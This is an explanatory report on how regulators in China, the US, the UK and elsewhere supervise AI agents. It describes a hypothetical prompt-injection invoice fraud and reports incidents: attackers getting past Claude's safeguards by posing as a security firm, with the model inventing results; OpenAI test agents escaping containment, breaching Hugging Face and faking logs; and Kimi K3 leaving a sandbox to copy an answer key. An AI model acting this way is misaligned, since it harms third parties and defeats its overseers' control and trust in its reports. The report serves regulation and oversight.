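# How governments and regulators supervise AI agents

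## What AI agents are and what it means to supervise them

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools and accounts, with little human intervention. A chatbot writes an answer for the reader to act on, whereas an agent with the right access can itself book a flight, change a program or pay a bill. Businesses and individuals now use agents widely, and public authorities are working out how to supervise them, often with laws that predate the technology. British regulators apply existing law, the European Union relies on product-safety legislation, and China uses both national standards and filing with the state. Singapore and the United States, along with several allied cyber-security agencies, have so far relied mainly on voluntary guidance.

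### Two official definitions

In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies, including the country's internet regulator, issued the Implementation Opinions, a policy document on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the official English wording, which defines agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This list of capacities is broad. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat, remembers the map, picks its own route and takes commands from a phone arguably has all five.

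In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of actions at its own discretion. CAISI limited its questions to systems that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". This limit is not part of the definition, but it may be a more useful test for supervisors.

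A program that reads suppliers' emails and writes a weekly note on prices probably counts as an agent in China, because it perceives, remembers, selects and produces something. It falls outside CAISI's request because it changes nothing outside itself. Once its owner lets it pay invoices, it falls within both the Chinese definition and CAISI's request. CAISI's request starts to cover programs roughly at the point where they can cause other people to lose money. It leaves out read-only assistants, even though an error in the weekly note can mislead whoever relies on it.

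The American wording has since moved closer to the Chinese wording. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote in October with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines "SI agents" as systems that take in information from their surroundings and act there on their own to reach a given goal. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a presidential order of 29 September made the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The new name does not indicate how capable a system is.

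Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds no agreed definition of an AI agent and expects any fixed one to go out of date as models improve. He prefers to focus on what agents do, and identifies five features that make them hard to govern: autonomy, tool use, action over many steps, influence on their surroundings, and adaptability.

### The parts of an agent and the people around it

Four parts of an agent matter most to a supervisor. The model, usually a large language model, interprets the situation and chooses the next action. Tools are the programs the agent uses to act, such as a mail client, a browser or a payment service. Memory is what the agent has stored from earlier steps or jobs. Permissions are what the agent is technically able and allowed to do, such as reading mail, running code or making payments.

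These parts work in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, the recent history and a list of tools. The model requests a tool, and the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the text the model receives in the next round. The loop repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. The model therefore receives the owner's instructions and material from strangers in one stream of text, and each round can begin without anyone checking the previous one. Much of the difficulty in securing agents comes from these two facts.

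A supervisor can probably learn more about an agent from its permissions than from its model. The same model can embarrass a firm if it has access to one mailbox, or empty the firm's bank account if it has access to that. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Chinese authorities want clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take alone. Singapore's voluntary framework of January 2026 recommends that human users grant an agent its permissions and that each agent have an identity traceable to an accountable person, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

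A developer builds the model or the agent, a provider offers the agent as a service, and a deployer uses it in its own organisation, where a user sets the task. The agent's actions reach third parties, such as a supplier who gets an order or a stranger who gets an email. CAISI's list of possible counterparties also includes web services, machinery and other agents. Third parties usually have no contract with the provider and may not know that an agent is involved. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents also widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers.

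The same article describes a small case in which the people an agent dealt with caused most of the trouble, without breaking into any system. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

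### AI security and the main weaknesses

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting others from what those systems do. English tends to call the first "security" and the second "safety", but Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, so translators have to choose. In Sinocism's bilingual text of the Implementation Opinions, *anquan* is translated as "safety" in the authorities' principles and as "security" in their call for tools to detect abnormal behaviour, so people who read only the English would not know that both passages use the same term.

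The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish "control incidents" from cybersecurity incidents, though one event can be both. An AI system is the source of a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to handle AI security within ordinary cyber security. The agencies reason that agents run on the same hardware, software and networks as other systems, and so face many of the same threats. The advice is sensible but incomplete, and the agencies themselves concede that controls designed for human staff do not always work for agents.

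- Prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent then acts against its user's wishes. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that leads a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.
- Excessive permissions: the owner gives the agent more access than the job needs, and anyone who gains influence over the agent gains that access too. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem.
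- Stolen credentials: agents prove who they are with secret keys or tokens. A thief who copies one can act under the agent's name, and the theft is easier where several agents share a key that never changes.
- Poisoned tools: attackers publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one, or compromise a tool already in use. The tool can then send instructions of its own back to the model.
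- Poisoned memory: false material enters the agent's stored notes and affects later jobs. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to CAISI's request, treats any stored context that an agent later takes as input as a route for persistent threats.

Attackers can combine these. In the six agencies' hypothetical scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool, gains the agent's access, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Agents can also do damage without an attacker, for example when a model achieves its literal goal in a way its owner would have forbidden. The terminology for these problems is not yet settled. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December.

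### Rules and supervision

Supervising compliance with a rule is a different job from writing it. A legislature might require AI agents to get human approval for payments above a certain sum. A supervisor then has to find out which firms run agents that make payments, whether the approval step exists, whether staff approve payments without reading the requests, and what to do about firms that fall short. Supervision is this continuing work of gathering information, examining firms and intervening. It requires staff, technical skill and legal powers, which even a good rule does not provide by itself.

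The usual supervisory tools range from mild to severe. Under a filing requirement, a firm registers its product with an authority, often with test results, before or soon after release. The authority then knows which products exist, at least among firms that comply. An information request obliges a firm to hand over specific material, such as contracts or an agent's logs, and works best when the authority already knows what to ask for. In an examination, officials review records and question staff, and can compare what the firm wrote down with what it does. In testing, officials or an outside laboratory check the system directly. They might run an agent in an isolated test environment, send it a hundred doctored invoices and count how many it pays.

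Orders and penalties come after a problem has surfaced. An authority may order a firm to stop offering an agent or to recall it. A recall can take minutes if the agent runs on the provider's own servers, but it may never be complete if customers run their own copies. Fines punish past conduct and give other firms a reason to take care, but they do little against a provider with no assets within the authority's reach.

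The Chinese authorities apply filing, testing and recall requirements to sensitive sectors and key industries, and leave everyday office uses largely to self-assessment and industry self-regulation. An agent that does office work and also moves money does not fit neatly into either category.

All these supervisory tools suit a car model, which stays much the same between inspections, better than they suit an agent. An agent can gain a new tool or permission in an afternoon, and its memory changes with every job. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. They are writing about the EU's AI Act, but any office that inspects once a year would have the same timing problem.

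### A purchasing agent and a doctored email

A hypothetical furniture maker with twelve employees subscribes to a purchasing agent from a software company, and the agent runs on another company's model. The firm lets the agent read the purchasing mailbox, compare suppliers' prices, keep a file of supplier details and pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros without human approval.

An email that appears to come from the timber supplier arrives with a plausible invoice for 4,800 euros. It also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details and treat the change as confirmed. The model processes the hidden text as an instruction, so the agent updates the supplier file and pays the money into a thief's account. The false details stay in the file, so the next payment would also go to the thief. Nobody at the firm notices until the supplier calls to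 ask for its money.

Four kinds of authority could take an interest, each at a different step.

| Step | Authority with a claim | What it would normally miss |
|---|---|---|
| The provider advertises the agent as safe for payments and sells it to the firm | Consumer authority | The attack and the transfer |
| The agent reads and stores emails with names, phone numbers and bank details | Data-protection authority | Whether the payment controls were adequate |
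| The doctored email arrives and the agent follows the hidden line | Cybersecurity authority | The sales claims and the money's later path |
| The agent pays the invoice | Financial authority | The email and what the model did with it |

The consumer authority has the weakest claim, because it would need to show that the advertising was misleading, and consumer law in many countries gives businesses little or no protection. The data-protection authority has an interest even before anything goes wrong, because suppliers' emails contain personal data. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* lists agents' excessive retention of data as a distinct privacy risk.

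If someone reports the theft, the cybersecurity authority can recognise it as an attack, but how to classify it is less obvious. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action caused by prompt injection as "instructed", because an adversary directed it, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. On that reading, the theft is mainly a cybersecurity incident, even though the agent made the payment.

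The financial authority is the regulator most directly concerned with the loss, but it supervises the bank, which received a valid order from its customer's account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity produce audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

The evidence, like the powers, is scattered, and the companies that hold it may be in four countries. The email host has the message, the provider has the record of the agent's steps, the developer may have the text that went into the model, and the bank has the transfer. A data-protection authority perhaps comes closest to seeing the whole case, since all four companies handle personal data, but its mandate covers how they handled that data, not whether an agent should have been able to pay an invoice on its own. Who should bear the 4,800 euros is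 a separate question for liability law.

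## The incidents that brought agents to regulators' attention

Between November 2025 and August 2026, four incidents made AI agents a practical concern for cybersecurity agencies, police and state attorneys general. One was misuse, in which people direct an agent towards a harmful goal. Another involved a risk of hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of someone else's agent, as the thief does in the furniture maker's case. In the other two, an agent exceeded its operator's limits while working on its assigned task, without any attacker involved.

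The type of incident helps a supervisor decide where to look first. If a customer misused the agent, the supervisor starts with how the provider checks its customers. If the agent was hijacked, it starts with the permissions the deployer granted. When an agent exceeds its task unprompted, the supervisor first questions whoever was running it.

### The espionage campaign run with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out most of the work. Claude Code can run commands and operate other software for its user. According to a summary of Anthropic's findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group that got past the model's safety features by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, which real security firms do all the time.

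The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, and a few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team found the campaign in mid-September 2025, and the company published its account two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

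The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and Anthropic holds most of the records needed to check it. The company also reported that Claude overstated its results and sometimes invented them, such as login details that did not work. The attackers therefore still had to check its output, which is a reason to doubt that it could have replaced a skilled team.

Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries, so police could investigate the case, but they can seldom arrest people who work for a foreign state. Anthropic was better placed to stop the campaign because the attackers were running it through its service. If they had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, no provider could have noticed the campaign.

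### OpenClaw and the Chinese warnings

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers. *OpenClaw* (2026), by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, dates its launch to November 2025. The agent can connect to chat applications such as WhatsApp, read and write files, manage a calendar and search the web. Owners decide how much of this to allow, and many apparently kept the default settings.

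The national software vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry first flagged the AI agent OpenClaw on 5 February 2026, finding that default or badly chosen settings left the agent open to attacks and data leaks (CGTN, 2026). Use kept growing, and *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that all the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation by 10 March. That evening CNCERT, the national emergency response team for computer networks, called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile".

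CNCERT was worried mainly about hijacking, including prompt injection through web pages (The Hacker News, 2026). Attackers who got in could easily take over the whole system. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that CNCERT also said careless installation and use had already caused some serious security problems. That description is vague, and the OpenClaw case is better evidence of how many people were exposed than of how many were harmed.

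The next day the ministry's database published "six dos and six don'ts" for users. These included installing official updates, limiting the agent's exposure to the internet and granting it only the access it needs, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The guidelines covered office work, IT operations, personal assistants and financial trading.

All of this was advice that did not oblige anyone to change a setting, and no provider could switch the agent off because each user was running a separate copy. The cloud platforms offering one-click installation were probably the closest thing to a point of control. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) reports that local governments adopted the agent as well as companies and individuals, so some of the warnings were addressed to other parts of the state. The craze was short-lived,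 though it is hard to know how much the warnings contributed to its end. The Chinese government's broader policy on agents followed in May.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

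OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had turned off the filters that block such activity in its products for the test. The agents could run programs and install software packages inside an isolated environment designed to keep them off the open internet. Their instructions were to attack test targets and did not include attacking another company.

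The agents got out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face for the answers. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets on its platform.

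Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines.

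When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. It guessed that they ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model, and either would have meant misuse by people. A victim often cannot tell which kind of incident it has suffered, because whoever ran the agent has the evidence needed to determine that.

OpenAI held that evidence, and its staff had seen signs of trouble well before July.

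| Date in 2026 | What happened, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
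| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to investigate, and they connect the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI and California differ on how the company found out. By OpenAI's account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff made the connection the next day after contacting Hugging Face about stolen credentials. California's Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. On either account, Hugging Face detected the break-in first.

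In the same complaint, the Attorney General rejects the popular picture of a "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If both are right, the breach is better evidence about how AI companies run internal tests than about the agents they sell. That would reassure customers somewhat, but it would do less to reassure other internet users, who have no say in how the tests are run.

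Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malicious intent would presumably make a criminal case harder to bring.

State attorneys general took the lead instead. Pennsylvania's Attorney General joined a coalition of 15 states, whose August letter demanded that OpenAI stop the tests in question until it could show that it could keep them under control (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena under the state's consumer protection laws (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware's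 Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, also served a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California went furthest by suing OpenAI. Its Attorney General opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, when the press was also reporting a Federal Trade Commission probe, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He filed the lawsuit on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every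 major AI laboratory has identified.

The consumer authority had the weakest claim in the furniture maker's case, but consumer law was the main legal tool in the Hugging Face case. This was because OpenAI had made public assurances about its safeguards that California can now call misleading. The state would have had fewer grounds to sue a company that had made no such promises.

### Kimi K3's escape from a test

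In early August 2026, the American research firm Frontier Security reported a milder case of an agent exceeding its task. It said that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. Frontier ran the test independently, using free software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Kimi K3 had a cybersecurity exercise to solve inside a test sandbox. Instead, it went online, downloaded the answer key and copied the solution, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). It did not try to break into other companies' websites, and there was no known harm to anyone outside the test.

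The risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) attributes the escape to a network misconfiguration in the test software, and The Next Web did not consider the escape especially clever. On this reading, the incident was mainly a containment failure. Frontier's Yaron Singer was more concerned that a publicly available model lacked the guardrails to prevent such behaviour. Both views can be true, but a mistake in the test software is much easier to correct than a model that people have already downloaded.

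There was no victim to file a complaint and no obvious offence to investigate. The firms and institutions involved were also spread across three countries. The British institute could repair its software but had no evident authority over Moonshot. Chinese regulators have power over the company, but not over copies of the model abroad.

Chinese officials were nevertheless watching such cases. In September the National Technical Committee 260, a Chinese standards body, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which cites industry reports, without naming any company, of models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and then entered real outside systems. The American and Chinese governments have also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but Thorbecke (2026) points out in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that such a channel helps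 only after something has gone wrong.

### How common such incidents are

Four cases in less than a year are a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents occur, partly because of how they became public. Anthropic found the espionage campaign by monitoring its own service. Hugging Face noticed a break-in and chose to publish, and Frontier happened to be running a test. Similar incidents that a company failed to notice or chose not to disclose would not appear in the public record.

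Few countries require companies to report such events, and those requirements are narrow. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents, but an official at the state's emergency office told a hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect most incidents to go unreported under existing laws.

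More incidents appear to have occurred than the public knows about. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Models at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also escaped test environments in the summer of 2026 and attacked real systems, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say*. Mission Local reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. The public learned of it only when Reuters reported it months later.

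To turn the figure of 80 into a rate, a regulator would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. Many of the known escapes happened in tests where models were asked to hack, sometimes with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent that books travel or pays invoices will exceed its instructions. There is no comparable count for misuse or hijacking, even from a single company.

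Collections of press reports cannot reliably fill the gap. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a machine-written entry, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), that places the test in the UK, apparently because the software came from there. Accounts also give different dates for Frontier's announcement, from 5 to 7 August.

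Independent investigations can reveal much more, but so far they have depended on the company's consent. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face incident. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their review to an 18-day period beginning on 26 June, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the breach.

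## Applying existing law: British regulators and financial supervisors

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under unfair-competition and nuisance laws written long before AI agents existed. British regulators rely on existing law as a general approach. They hold that a firm's duties stay the same when it uses an agent, and that the authorities that already enforce those duties should continue to do so. Financial supervisors also have to worry about what happens when many firms' agents act at once, and some now doubt that the existing rules are enough.

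### The case for existing law

A British bank must not mislead its customers, whether through a clerk or an AI agent. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, says the same consumer protection rules apply to AI products, including agents, as to "any other product or service" (CMA, 2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated financial firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when another company supplied the AI system.

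Attaching duties to firms avoids the problem of defining an AI agent, which a law on agents has to solve. A program that reads suppliers' emails and writes a weekly note would count as an agent under some official definitions but not others. A rule about a bank's duties to its customers applies whether or not the program counts as an agent.

Existing regulators can also act at once. On 8 October 2026 the data-protection regulator, the Information Commission (still known as the ICO), announced enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents had reportedly got round protections and reached external systems. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes the ICO's technology director, Richard Nevinson, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has not found anyone in breach, but it needed no new statute to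 make these enquiries. A new AI authority would have had to hire staff first, and would presumably have known much less about data protection.

Agent-specific rules might also become outdated quickly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans no extra regulations for AI and prefers principles to detailed prescriptions because the technology changes so fast. Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. In March the four main digital regulators published a paper on agents, DRCF's *The future of agentic AI*. Most agents then needed close supervision and could handle only a few steps, according to the summary in FIN.'s *DRCF explores agentic AI*. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* notes that the two most autonomous categories in the paper were still largely theoretical. By early November Meta's personal agent, Muse, had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada, according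 to Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*. Detailed rules written for the agents available in March would probably have needed rewriting before they took effect.

The approach seems to have helped adoption, at least in banking. In late 2025 British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trying out agents for customer-facing tasks. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) credits this partly to the FCA's regulatory sandbox, where firms can try out AI products under supervision, and to its live testing scheme. Banks were unsure how the EU's AI Act would treat agents in finance. The faster adoption is evidence that firms find the British approach convenient, but it is little evidence of whether customers are safer.

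The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), warned against introducing more regulation or guidance prematurely, but its members would bear much of the cost of any new rules. Self-interest is a less obvious concern with the Mills Review, which examined for the FCA how AI could reshape retail finance by 2030 and beyond. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review recommended neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform of the existing framework.

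These arguments are good for deciding which duties apply, but they don't show whether a regulator can find out what an agent does and step in early enough. Britain had a practical test of that in November.

### The joint statement and the letter to ministers

The CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. They also described the work each had under way and how they would keep collaborating.

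A single job can involve several of these regulators, as with the furniture maker's doctored invoice. According to the law firm Wiggin, businesses had already told the DRCF that they wanted the regulators to be consistent with one another. A joint statement makes contradictory advice less likely, but each regulator still enforces only its own law.

On 16 November the four DRCF members wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the Minister for AI to update them on this work and set out what they expected of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Above all, they expected developers to talk to regulators "early and openly" before a launch. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", although some firms had been constructive.

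That sentence names no company, but it reveals a weakness in the approach. Unless a product needs a licence, its developer can launch it before answering regulators' questions, so regulators often depend on the developer to tell them what is coming. The words "across the relevant regulators" also suggest that some developers spoke to one authority but not another. Telling a consumer authority about a new agent early does little to help a financial authority that wasn't told.

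Loosemore, who writes on digital government, welcomes the letter but notes that the regulators are mainly concerned with consumers. To his knowledge, nobody senior in government had published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens. He argues that the norms for public services should not become a subset of those for online shopping, because the consequences are often profound and redress is harder.

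A hypothetical benefits claim shows why he may be right. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the buyer can return them, but an agent that enters the wrong income on a benefits form may cost its user several months' rent or expose the user to an accusation of fraud. The department would need to decide whether to accept forms from agents at all, how to confirm that the claimant had authorised the agent, and who was responsible for a mistake. The CMA can require the agent's supplier to be honest about the agent's limits, but it cannot settle those questions for the department.

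### Meta's launch of Muse

Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, eight days after the letter, and three of the regulators came away with different results.

The CMA had been talking to Meta for several weeks, since the company told it about the launch plans. Meta then changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA expects suppliers to describe accurately how an agent works and to warn users of its limitations, at sign-up and during use. Users should be able to see the consequences of giving an agent more access or autonomy, and to change those settings easily. The terms should also not surprise users about who is responsible when something goes wrong. A clause in the small print that made the user liable for every payment would presumably be such a surprise.

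The ICO, the data-protection regulator, had also spoken to Meta before the launch. According to its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how the product uses their personal data. Including the wider public matters because an agent with access to a mailbox also reads messages from people who never signed up for it. Meta committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the ICO scrutinise the technology and users' feedback as the product develops.

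The FCA was less successful, as Meta declined its request to test Muse jointly before the launch. *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, described the refusal at a panel discussion on launch day. An earlier DRCF exercise had concluded that development was outpacing assurance. It had suggested that developers release new capabilities in stages so that they could be monitored in real time, and a joint test would have served much the same purpose.

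The CMA won better terms for consumers within weeks, which supports relying on existing law. The FCA's experience is evidence against doing so, because the company refused to let the regulator examine the product and the launch went ahead. The ICO's scheme is mixed evidence. It gives the regulator a continuing view of Muse, but Meta volunteered for it and could presumably withdraw, leaving the ICO with its ordinary legal powers.

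Regulators rely partly on customers. The CMA encourages them to check an agent's permissions when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and perhaps to start slowly. The DRCF regulators have also set up an online form for people to describe their experience of Muse and other agents. The form costs little to run, but it only captures problems that users notice, and the furniture maker in the earlier example learned of the theft only when its supplier called.

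### What the FCA expects of firms

On the day of the launch, the FCA also set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). They cover technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

A regulated firm that uses agents must show that it understands how much autonomy they have, what risks they create and which controls would work in real time and under stress. It is also subject to the Consumer Duty, the FCA's general rule that firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA can apply this duty to agents as written, but a firm may not know in advance how much testing is enough to make a harm unforeseeable.

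Firms must also prepare for agents that belong to their customers. The FCA wants them to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also asks them to consider whether to accept agents' payment instructions at all. The furniture maker's bank had no particular reason to hesitate, but a bank that took the FCA's questions seriously might call the customer when an agent instructs a payment to newly changed bank details.

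For technology companies, the question is whether they need the FCA's authorisation. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports the regulator's warning that a company does not escape financial regulation by labelling itself a technology provider. The answer depends on what the agent does. An assistant that explains how loans work may well stay outside the rules, but if it arranges a loan for its user, its provider may need authorisation as a credit broker. Payment services, financial promotions and financial advice raise the same issue. Parliament sets this boundary, so the FCA cannot extend it on its own to cover a troublesome product.

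An agent can also start providing a regulated service after launch, when its provider adds a tool or a permission. The FCA therefore plans to assess these services continuously, including how they change. But it would have to notice a change itself, because a provider it doesn't supervise has no routine reason to report one. The FCA says it will use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without authorisation, but some customers may already have relied on the service by the time it acts.

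The FCA has tried to get closer to developers by offering them help. Its AI Lab has a new Agentic Academy, and its "Supercharged Sandbox" gives firms real-world data and computing resources for tests, according to Charltons Quantum. In June, the FCA's chief executive conceded in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation, and he called for more collaboration. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) highlighted the FCA's statement that "it expects to be in the room". Meta's refusal five months later suggests that this expectation has little force when a company does not want the regulator involved.

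British regulators rely on existing law but are also developing guidance specific to agents. The CMA published guidance on agents earlier in 2026. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that on 30 November the FCA followed its page with examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers. The ICO is collecting evidence for guidance and a statutory code on agentic AI. Regulators can revise guidance much faster than Parliament can amend a statute, so guidance is a sensible way to limit the problem of dated rules, but it cannot fill gaps in the law itself. Neely notes that the ICO acknowledges that current ways of training foundation models make compliance with data-protection law technically difficult, and that it has raised the matter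 with the government.

### How many agents could move a market

Consumer and data-protection regulators mostly examine one firm at a time, while the Bank of England also oversees the stability of the whole financial system. Its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, has raised the most serious doubts about the British approach. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said of the existing rules, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She added that having a human approve every action was unlikely to be realistic.

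One of her concerns is herding, in which market participants make the same trade at the same time. If agents respond alike to the same trigger, they could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress. The process might run as follows:

1. A false headline about a large company reaches many trading agents at the same moment.
2. Agents with similar models, data or instructions reach the same decision and sell.
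3. The sales exceed what buyers will take at the current price, so the price falls.
4. The agents receive the lower price as new information. Some treat it as confirmation of the headline and others hit a preset loss limit, so they sell more.
5. Agents that might have bought hold back for the same reasons, and the price keeps falling until something outside the loop interrupts it.

This sequence can happen without any agent malfunctioning or communicating with another. Breeden thinks the danger would be greater if agents' objectives also drifted from what their owners intended.

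Supervising firms one at a time could miss the risk that their agents all act alike. Suppose that 40 funds each run an agent with a 5% chance, on any given day, of selling £10 million of a certain share. If the agents decide independently, two of them sell on an average day, for a total of £20 million, and the chance that all 40 sell on the same day is practically zero. If the agents always decide alike, the average is still £20 million a day, but all 40 funds sell on about one day in 20, for a total of £400 million, and none sell on the other days. A supervisor who inspected any single fund would see the same 5% chance and the same £10 million sale in both cases, because a fund's own records don't show how its decisions correlate with those of other funds.

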